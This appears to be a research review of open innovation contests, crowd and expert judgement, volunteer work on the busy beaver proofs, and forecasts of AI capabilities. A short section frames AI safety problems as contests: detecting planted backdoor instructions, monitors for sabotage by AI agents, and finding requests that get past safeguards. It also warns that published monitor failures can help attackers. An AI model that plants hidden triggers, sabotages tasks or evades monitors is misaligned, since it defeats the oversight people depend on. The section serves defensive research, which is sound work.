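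The other 106 contestants did not beat the in-house program on accuracy. A contest program picked at random would probably have been worse than the insider's, but the sponsor could test them all and keep the best. Contestants reported spending 2,684 hours in total, about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, for just over $2 an hour in prize money. The insider who wrote idAb was not given the same time to improve it for this particular score. So the contest shows that a crowd can cheaply improve on an insider's existing solution, but not whether the insider could have done as well with equal effort.

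*Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* describes three later contests whose winners also outperformed established algorithms. But the paper presents them as examples of success, so we can't infer from them how often such contests fail.

### Outsiders as judges of other people's ideas

In all these contests, people who knew the problem well wrote the test or judged the entries. Giving that job to outsiders is much riskier. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how judges' distance from a subject affects the scores they give.

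A US medical school had invited short research proposals on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists to evaluate them, including some who had never published on these diseases and some who had. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators couldn't see the applicants' names or each other's scores.

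To measure distance, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications:

similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

Here a is 1 if the proposal has a given keyword and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the number of the evaluator's papers with that keyword. The sums run over all the keywords. The result is 0 if the proposal and evaluator have no keywords in common and approaches 1 as their keyword profiles become more similar. The researchers ranked all the proposal-evaluator pairs from closest to most distant.

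On average, evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own work about one point out of ten lower than the most distant ones. The researchers had assigned proposals at random, so the distance itself must have caused the difference. The choice of judges also had a large effect on which proposals ranked highest. When the researchers ranked proposals by only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved 31.8 places out of 150.

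Boudreau and colleagues think that experts gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise because they noticed more faults in them. Self-interest could also explain the lower scores, since a scientist might want to hold back a rival. But then the effect should have been especially strong for the closest proposals, or for close proposals that were also highly novel, and it wasn't in either case. Distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than those of close evaluators, but they were higher, and averaging more of them wouldn't remove this shared leniency.

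Evaluators also gave sharply lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, although a little novelty helped. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The novelty finding is weaker evidence of bias than the result for distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random and highly novel ideas may be worse on average.

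Nobody knows which proposals in the experiment were actually good, so the closest experts may have been either accurate or too harsh. Their rankings seemed to reflect finer differences among the best proposals, which is some indirect evidence that they were accurate. But Li's earlier study of committees at the National Institutes of Health suggests that closeness can make reviewers more generous, because proposals that cited a committee member's work were more likely to win funding. Those committees could see applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, which may explain the difference.

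All 142 evaluators were medical researchers, with an average of 101 publications, so the study didn't test lay judges. Even within this group, a funder who compares raw scores will favour proposals that happened to get distant reviewers. Someone choosing between AI safety proposals could have the closest experts look for faults, then adjust the scores for how harshly each reviewer usually scores and how close they are to the subject. Boudreau and colleagues also suggest telling reviewers how novel each proposal is and warning them that reviewers tend to mark novelty down.

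### How volunteers' judgements become reliable

But large groups of untrained people have judged some things very well. In the 2000s the Sloan Digital Sky Survey photographed far more galaxies than astronomers could classify by eye. The largest professional attempt covered only 50,000, according to *Galaxy Zoo 1*. A website called Galaxy Zoo asked the public to classify the survey's galaxies. Between July 2007 and February 2009, volunteers sorted the pictures into six categories, such as elliptical galaxies, clockwise spirals and mergers.

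About 100,000 people contributed more than 40 million classifications of nearly a million galaxies, or over 40 per galaxy on average. Lintott and colleagues (2008) found the results consistent with professional astronomers' classifications of some of the same galaxies.

Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had a much easier job than the medical school's evaluators. They had to recognise a shape, which most people can learn to do in minutes, and the organisers could check a sample of their answers against professionals' answers. Projects like this generally use three methods to turn individual answers into a reliable catalogue.

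**Training items.** Volunteers practise on pictures that professionals have already classified. This teaches the task and shows who has understood it. Organisers can also mix such pictures into the real work to measure each person's accuracy.

**Repeated classification.** Several people classify each picture and the organisers take the majority answer. Suppose each volunteer correctly tells a spiral galaxy from an elliptical one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority answer is then right 84% of the time with 5 volunteers, 90% with 9, and 98% with 25.

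**Weighting by past agreement.** People who have been right more often get a larger say. If volunteers err independently and both answers are equally likely at the outset, the best weight for someone with accuracy p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A volunteer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% volunteer therefore narrowly outvotes five 60% volunteers who disagree with her. If there aren't enough training items to measure accuracy, organisers can start with equal weights, find the majority answers, and score each volunteer by how often they agree with the majority. They then use those scores to set new weights, and repeat the process until the answers stop changing.

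All of this depends on volunteers making different mistakes. A distant galaxy's spiral arms may be so faint that most people think it is elliptical. If 60% of volunteers misread such a picture, a majority vote of 25 will be wrong about 85% of the time, and collecting more votes makes a wrong result more likely. Weighting volunteers by agreement can't fix this, because it reduces the influence of those who noticed the arms. The organisers need some pictures for which they know the true answer from another source, such as a better telescope.

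In Foldit, an online game about protein structure, players without training in biochemistry fold a protein on screen. Instead of relying on votes, the game scores each shape by how physically plausible it is. Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues credit the players with solving structure problems that expert research programmes had failed to solve. Players can also write their own folding algorithms, and the best of these performed as well as algorithms from universities. As in the programming contest, one excellent answer is enough, and the score helps to find it.

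### Volunteers prove the fifth busy beaver number

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check an answer completely. Volunteers recently used this kind of checking in work on Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a short table of rules. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run forever. The fifth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape.

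In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record meant showing that every machine still running after that point would run forever, and no single method can do this for all possible machines. Allen Brady, who had published the proof of the fourth number in 1983 and must have known the problem as well as almost anyone, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

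Tristan Stérin started a website for a collaborative attempt in 2022, and the group finished the proof in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did it. Hundreds of people took part. Most were students or software workers with no academic affiliation, and some never gave their real names. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which could prove that a large family of machines never stops. The website kept a public count of the machines still unsolved. The group trusted a decider only after another contributor had independently reproduced it with matching results and someone had written a proof that it was correct.

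Then a contributor known only as mxdys released a proof written in Coq, software that checks every logical step. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, of which only 13 needed individual proofs. Anyone who trusts Coq can confirm what the proof establishes by reading a 121-line file.

Without this kind of checking, nobody could be sure for almost 20 years how much an earlier attempt had solved. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that he said settled all but 43 of the five-state machines, but it contained some 6,000 lines of undocumented code, and other people struggled to verify it. His ideas turned out to be extremely useful. The group simplified and improved one of his techniques, which then settled more than 99% of the machines that weren't caught in simple loops.

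No university had a comparable team working on the problem, so the project doesn't show that amateurs beat professionals at a task both attempted. Participants also didn't contribute equally. The paper has 19 authors, including a few academics, and Coq specialists joined later to review the proof.

Soon afterwards, in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao launched a similar effort, the Equational Theories Project, which posed 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. It required proofs in Lean, another proof checker, from the start. According to Blanchard and colleagues, more than 50 people contributed and finished within a few months. Neither project offered a cash prize, and automatic checking let contributors use strangers' work without having to trust them.

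### What AI systems have taken over

AI systems now do much of what these volunteers did. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of most proteins without any players, and neural networks trained on volunteers' answers sort galaxies for large surveys.

AI's role in mathematics changed later and very quickly. Nobody used AI code completion to write the Coq proof of the fifth busy beaver number, and AI had only limited success in Tao's project. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that in July 2026 a contributor used Claude to translate almost all of the Coq proof into Lean. Translations for the last two machines followed within eleven days. In August, according to BusyBeaverWiki, another contributor used Claude to prove the value of a related number.

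The group is now working on the sixth busy beaver number, which is far harder. On 30 October 2026 it had 608 machines left to settle, counting equivalent machines as one, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The same page says AI has helped with a substantial share of the recent work. BusyBeaverWiki also calls AI solvers a large factor in September's rise in solved machines.

AI can also settle open conjectures that no volunteer has prepared in this way. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 492 open conjectures about number sequences and accepted only formal proofs in Lean. The best model settled 147 of them, or 30%.

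An organisation with a problem whose answers a computer can check should therefore probably try AI systems before it pays for a crowd. It may still want the crowd afterwards, because outsiders bring their own tools. In the busy beaver project, for example, volunteers now choose which machines to work on and run the AI systems themselves.

### What a sponsor must supply

The hardest part for the sponsor is usually stating the problem. The description has to be precise enough for a stranger to start work and general enough for people from other fields to recognise the problem. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* gives an example from genetics. The sponsors wanted a faster version of one calculation in PLINK, a program of about 98,000 lines. They extracted the relevant function, described the task in general mathematical terms and removed the genetics from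 the example data. Contestants could run the existing code almost immediately and see what they had to beat.

The test must be easy to run and hard to cheat. In the genetics contest, an entry's results had to match PLINK's to within 0.1%, so nobody could gain speed by giving up accuracy. The organisers of the antibody contest made three sets of test data. Contestants could see the first set. They couldn't see the second, but could submit programs to be scored on it as often as they liked. The organisers kept the third for the final scores, in case someone had tuned a program to the second. They warn that contestants will find any accidental pattern in the data that helps their score, and will probably exploit it.

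The prize matters less than one might expect. On InnoCentive, problems with larger prizes attracted fewer submissions, probably because they were harder. Among submitters, wanting the money predicted winning, but enjoying the problem predicted it more strongly. Galaxy Zoo and the busy beaver project did not pay their volunteers. Sponsors will presumably have to pay more for problems that are dull or require expensive equipment.

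Failure can take several forms, and some are easy to miss:

- Few people submit anything. Some InnoCentive problems received no submissions at all. The statement may be unclear, or the problem may need equipment or data that outsiders don't have.
- Many people submit and nobody passes. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that the firm may have split up a larger problem badly or framed it in a way that doesn't lend itself to a solution.
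- An entry passes the test and then fails in use. The sponsor will find this out only by trying it on new data from the real setting.
- Nobody can tell whether an entry works, as with Georgiev's program.

Winning solutions on InnoCentive arrived an average of 84 days after the firm posted the problem. A sponsor who has seen nothing promising after several months may do better to rewrite the problem than to extend the deadline.

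### AI safety problems of this kind

Some AI safety problems already have a cheap test, or a sponsor could build one:

| Problem | Test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave | The sponsor planted the instruction and knows the answer | Misbehaviour that nobody planted |
| Build a monitor that spots sabotage by AI agents | The share of known sabotage it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms | Methods of sabotage that are not in the test data |
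| Prove that the software confining a model meets its specification | A proof checker | Mistakes in the specification |
| Find a request that gets past a model's safeguards | The model gives a forbidden answer | Nothing about this request, but failed attempts don't prove the model safe |

The last of these resembles what people already do when they report flaws in AI products. It suits a crowd particularly well because only one attempt has to succeed.

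In a contest to detect instructions planted in AI models, a contestant may learn to detect traces left by the planting, just as programmers exploit accidental patterns in test data. Her method could then win the prize but be useless against deception that arose during ordinary training. The sponsor can reduce this risk by having several teams plant instructions in different ways and keeping one team's models for the final test, but can't remove it without real examples of such deception.

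Many of the most important safety questions, including whether a model will behave well in situations unlike any it has encountered, have no such test. A prize for the best answer would go to whoever persuaded the judges, and the medical school's experiment suggests that the result would depend heavily on who the judges were.

Publishing an AI safety problem can help attackers. InnoCentive could hide a firm's name, but anonymity wouldn't stop an attacker from using a detailed account of how a company's monitor fails. The company could give a simplified version to vetted outsiders, but the crowd would then be smaller and less varied. It should also limit how many times each person can submit to the private test, because one contestant with an AI system can now try thousands of variations and keep whichever happens to score best.

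## Generalist forecasters against subject experts

A forecast can't be tested in advance, so people have to decide whose to trust. In a long-running study of political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the obvious choice, subject experts. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, is famous for the conclusion that most experts did little better than chance and no better than "dilettantes", as the Institute for Progress's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) summarises it.

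The dilettantes, however, were experts with PhDs who were forecasting outside their precise area. Leech found this when he went back to Tetlock's book after reviewing the evidence on forecasters and experts in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022). Tetlock doesn't define "dilettante" until the last appendix, which may be why so many readers misremember the result. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists. The book is therefore evidence that a specialist in Russian politics has little advantage over a specialist in Chinese politics when both forecast events in Russia. It isn't evidence about skilled generalists, because nobody had identified any yet.

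### How the Good Judgment Project chose its forecasters

Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five university and industry teams that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, selected for its forecasting tournament, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*. Intelligence officials chose more than 200 questions, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best pooling method was on the correct side of 50% for 86.2% of its daily forecasts.

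*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who had made more than 150,000 forecasts over two years, and found that they were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the average member of the public. The project trained some volunteers in probability and put some into teams, and both steps improved accuracy. Each year it also moved its new superforecasters into separate elite teams.

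The superforecasters became more accurate after they were selected, but by then they were working with other excellent forecasters, so their later scores reflect both their own skill and their teammates' help. A board that hires one superforecaster to work alone should probably expect somewhat less accuracy.

The tournament compared the project with other teams of outsiders. The well-known comparison with insiders came from a newspaper column.

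### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 David Ignatius of the Washington Post wrote that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. People now usually support the claim with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and three colleagues. The column can't have relied on the paper's full results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of the paper's questions had closed when the column appeared.

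Goldstein and colleagues used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Intelligence analysts had forecast the same events on an internal prediction market. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the pooled forecast. Leech and Yagudin report these results:

| Forecasters | Pooling method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
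| Analysts with access to secret information | Prediction market | 0.23 |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | Prediction market | About the same as the analysts' |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | Simple average | Notably worse than the analysts' |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | Weighted average, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.15 |

The project's best score, 0.15, is about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23. It came from a weighted average of predictions by thousands of ordinary forecasters and several dozen superforecasters, not from superforecasters alone. Leech and Yagudin first described the winners as superforecasters too, but corrected their review after a reader, Tim Oliver, objected. Good Judgment confirmed he was right and revised its own website.

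Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect comparison instead. The following year, a prediction market was run with only superforecasters, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the weighted average's. If the same had been true a year earlier, superforecasters would have beaten the analysts by a wide margin. This inference is plausible, but it combines results from two years with different questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

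The difference in pooling methods is a bigger problem. A market pooled the analysts' forecasts, while the project used an average weighted by each forecaster's past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. Goldstein and colleagues also picked this average after the event from about 20 candidate methods, although they replied that several others were within 2% of it. When both groups used a market, the gap almost disappeared.

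Other data from the project suggest that pooling can make this much difference. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to markets or to polls, in which people state probabilities. The markets beat the simple average of the polls. But polls of teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and recalibrated the result. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, traders had to state their beliefs before every trade. Pooling those beliefs gave forecasts at least as accurate as the market prices the same people produced.

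Pooling may not explain the whole gap, though. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a further analysis of tournament data, found that markets and team polls were statistically tied and that small elite crowds beat larger ones. Oliver also argued that nobody had separated the effect of pooling from other possible causes, such as the $150 gift cards the project's volunteers received for a year's work. We can't say how much of the 35% is due to the people.

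It is also unclear how well the analysts represent insiders. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, doubted that they were answering as subject experts, since a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the value of the rouble. Much of the information that could settle this is classified.

The analysts on the market may also have been unusually good forecasters. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018) found the market more accurate than 41 intelligence reports. The reports used words instead of numbers, so readers had to translate them into probabilities. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), Mandel replied that the market's analysts were a small, self-selected group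 who received clear feedback on their accuracy. He also found that the reports tended to score better when their readers were better forecasters themselves, so the scores may partly reflect the readers' skill.

The fairest comparison in Goldstein's data is between the two markets, where volunteers with public information did about as well as self-selected analysts who also had classified information. This result is much weaker than the 30% claim, but still surprising.

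### Do people overrate secret information?

The analysts had secret information but didn't clearly win, perhaps because they trusted it too much. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge information about US foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, people rated government documents more highly when they were secret.

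The third experiment used a real 1978 memo from the National Security Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some readers that the memo had been secret until recently and others that it had always been public. According to the researchers' account, which Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, readers who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate, and thought the council's decisions had been wiser.

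In a CIA journal article, *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, Mercado (2005) complained that too many policymakers and intelligence officers assume covert information is superior, when open sources often equal or surpass it.

The experiments measured how people rate information, and nobody has tested whether overrating secrets made the analysts' forecasts worse. The secrets may also have had little bearing on many of the questions. But a board could easily overrate a company's unpublished results in the same way. When an insider cites one, the board can ask how much that result would change the forecast if a rival had published it last month.

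### How few good comparisons there are

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few other studies that compared generalist forecasters with experts. In the one they considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of the health study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. In the rest, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good pooled forecast.

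Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research in the review didn't include any superforecasters. That is a fair criticism of using the review to judge superforecasters, but it also means that much of the published evidence can't support claims that they beat experts. Hatch favoured combining superforecasters and experts.

### 208 experts predict an experiment

In a cleaner comparison from economics, DellaVigna and Pope (2016, *Predicting Experimental Results*) asked experts and non-experts the same questions about a finished experiment whose results were unpublished. Nearly 10,000 online workers had spent ten minutes pressing two keys in turn, scoring a point for each pair. Each group of about 550 workers had a different incentive, such as a small payment per 100 points or a donation to charity.

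Forecasters saw the average scores for three of these treatments and predicted the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 academics, mostly economists and psychologists with an interest in behaviour, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. On any single treatment, about 37% of the experts beat the average, but they were mostly different people each time.

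| Number of experts averaged | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 169 |
| 5 | 114 |
| 20 | 99 |
| 208 | 93 |

Averaging the forecasts of five experts brought more than two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy that averaging all 208 did. Choosing more distinguished experts would not have helped. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics overall. Experts with more citations did slightly worse. Having written a paper on the subject of a treatment made no detectable difference, and the data were precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5%. The experts had predicted that their most-cited colleagues would do better and that PhD students would do worse.

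All 208 experts already knew a good deal about how people respond to incentives, so the result doesn't show that such knowledge is useless. DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, MBA students and 762 online workers. The undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, the MBA students were clearly less accurate, and the online workers were much worse.

But the non-experts' main mistake was to guess consistently too low. They ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship, the typical individual in every group scored about 0.4. The online workers' pooled forecast scored 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts. A board might therefore learn something from outsiders about which of two safeguards will fail more often, even if the outsiders have little idea how often either will fail.

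### Finding the best non-experts

DellaVigna and Pope then tried to pick out the most accurate non-experts in advance. The most useful clue was how accurately someone forecast the average score of workers paid 4 cents per 100 points. A careful forecaster could estimate this fairly closely because the survey had already given the results for 1 cent and 10 cents. DellaVigna and Pope combined this clue with measures of effort and confidence. They set the weights using nine-tenths of the forecasters, applied them to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had covered everyone. That way, they never chose people using the forecasts on which they would later judge them.

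On the remaining treatments, the average forecast of the top 20% of online workers missed by 73 points, while the experts' average forecast missed by 95. Individually, the selected workers only came close to the experts. The average individual error was 272 points across all online workers and 175 across the experts, so selecting the best workers closed most of the gap and averaging their forecasts closed the rest.

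The same procedure did not improve on the full group of experts. DellaVigna and Pope attribute this to greater variation among non-experts. A crowd of online workers contains some very good forecasters and many poor ones, so even a crude test removes a lot of error. Experts are more alike, so a test removes less. Offering another group of workers a larger reward for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that the poor forecasters weren't simply failing to try.

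The top 20% of online workers were still about 150 people. A board that wants a similar crowd would need to test several hundred candidates on questions that resemble the real ones. All 15 treatments concerned the same ten-minute task, so success on one was likely to carry over to the others. It is much less clear that someone who forecasts benchmark scores well will also forecast regulation well.

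### When experts clearly beat the public

Unselected members of the public often predict badly. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026) used a 2020 survey experiment in Germany that asked three groups of respondents whether school spending should rise. The first group received no additional information, the second was first told how much the country already spent per pupil, and the third could click to find out. The paper asked 127 economics professors and 1,024 members of the public to predict what share of each group would favour an increase.

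| Group in the experiment | Actual share | Economists' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received no information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Learned current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to learn current spending | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The economists predicted the level of support more accurately than the public every time, though their predictions were always too low. They expected that giving people the information would reduce support by 16 percentage points, close to the actual drop of 18, while the public expected a drop of only 6. The public was closer on the effect of letting people click, predicting a drop of 7 points when the economists predicted 12 and the actual drop was 5. But the public wrongly expected the option to click to reduce support slightly more than the information itself.

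Grewenig and colleagues also told some members of the public that 78% of people had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before, which was almost exactly the right answer. Their average forecast rose only from 47% to 53%. Giving outsiders good information is therefore not enough if they don't know how much weight to put on it.

This is consistent with DellaVigna and Pope, whose unselected online workers also did much worse than experts. Grewenig and colleagues didn't select members of the public by their accuracy on other questions. They also found that education economists forecast no better than other economists, but only about 8% of the professors, or roughly ten people, had published in education economics, so the finding is weak evidence on its own.

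In a harder test, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020 to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic up to the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modellers, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The table gives each group's median forecast for three of the four questions.

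| UK outcome by the end of 2020 | Actual or later estimate | Experts | Most numerate quarter of laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |

Being good with numbers didn't make up for not knowing the subject. The experts may simply have known the early published estimates of deaths per 1,000 infections, but knowing where to find good estimates is a large part of expertise. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, healthcare workers also predicted better than other people, though both groups underestimated the size of the pandemic.

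The experts were also overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone to answer four questions with ranges that each had a 75% chance of containing the true answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and the most numerate laypeople's contained 0.7.

Recchia and colleagues warn against assuming that untrained experts would also beat practised forecasters. They cite an analysis in which the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, appears to have outperformed disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But a panel of experts came closer than the crowd on the number of US deaths by the end of 2020. In May of that year, the crowd's median forecast was 197,000 and the panel forecast 256,000. The official count was 379,705.

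Unselected outsiders sometimes forecast better than experts. *Trust the Experts?* (Goodspeed, 2022) compared American consumers' inflation forecasts with those of professionals between 1960 and 2022. The professionals were generally more accurate when inflation was low and stable, but the average consumer forecast was more accurate when inflation was high or shifting between regimes. Perhaps the professionals relied too heavily on patterns from calmer years. Experts on a technology changing as quickly as AI could make the same error, though a few inflationary periods in one country are weak evidence for that.

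### Whom a board should ask

A board without time to test anyone should ask several subject experts and average their answers. Five is a reasonable number, and the experts don't need to be the most eminent or most specialized in their field. Prominence may even be a warning sign. Recchia and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that the experts who most often advised policymakers and spoke to the media tended to be more overconfident.

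Outsiders are worth adding if they have a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. Such people can match experts and sometimes beat them, especially as a group. If they have no record, the board can give them a short test on questions whose answers it knows and they don't, such as the results of the company's last few unpublished evaluations. Polling the public, or staff in unrelated departments, is a poor way to estimate a number.

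The advice about specialists may not hold for AI. Most of these studies concern politics, economic behaviour or disease, where an educated person starts with some relevant knowledge. In 2022, Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise matters more in machine learning, because forecasting new capabilities requires some understanding of how they arise, but they were only 40% confident of this. Forecasting tournaments on AI have since begun to test it.

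## Forecasting AI capabilities: who came closest

Results on the AI forecasting questions that have resolved since 2022 mostly support Leech and Yagudin's suspicion about expertise. Subject experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that happened, although both groups underestimated it. A self-selected crowd who follow AI closely forecast most 2025 benchmark scores well. Nobody has yet scored AI company staff and outsiders on the same questions.

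### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute opened its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts, and the 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

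| Measure | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The table compares subject experts with generalists, so it can't show how insiders would have done.

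The Olympiad forecasts convert to Brier scores if we treat gold by July 2025 as a yes-or-no event:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Subject experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have got by saying 50%. They also look fairly similar, even though the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability, because when an unlikely event happens, the Brier score differs little between small probabilities.

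A single miss like this proves little, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. All four misses are in the same direction, but they probably share a cause. One unexpected run of progress in AI could raise all four results, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. This near tie seems to hide a difference in habits. The superforecasters expected less change, and that hurt them on AI but helped them on climate technology:

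| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Subject experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, millions of tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

More questions about AI would probably have favoured the experts in the tournament, while more questions about green technology would probably have favoured the superforecasters. A board that reads "superforecasters match experts" should therefore ask which questions the comparison was based on.

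Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules.

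### Did forecasters always expect too little of AI?

An earlier experiment found the same gap between experts and superforecasters. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both groups put very little probability on scores as high as AI systems reached. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The researchers may have learned faster because they understood why the first forecasts had failed, though two years is a short record.

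An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined an AI forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the website Metaculus. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Raising every forecast on the assumption that forecasters underestimate AI would therefore have made some of them worse.

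AI researchers have also judged the pace of AI progress well. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing high school essays. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared those predictions with events and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". However, the period they forecast included several slower years, and similar researchers did far worse on the period that followed.

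### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The cleanest test so far covers a single year. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts.

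Epoch AI, a research group, later compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The published results don't separate AI company staff from the others, so we can't tell from the survey whether working at a company made forecasts more accurate.

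| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
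| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
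| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

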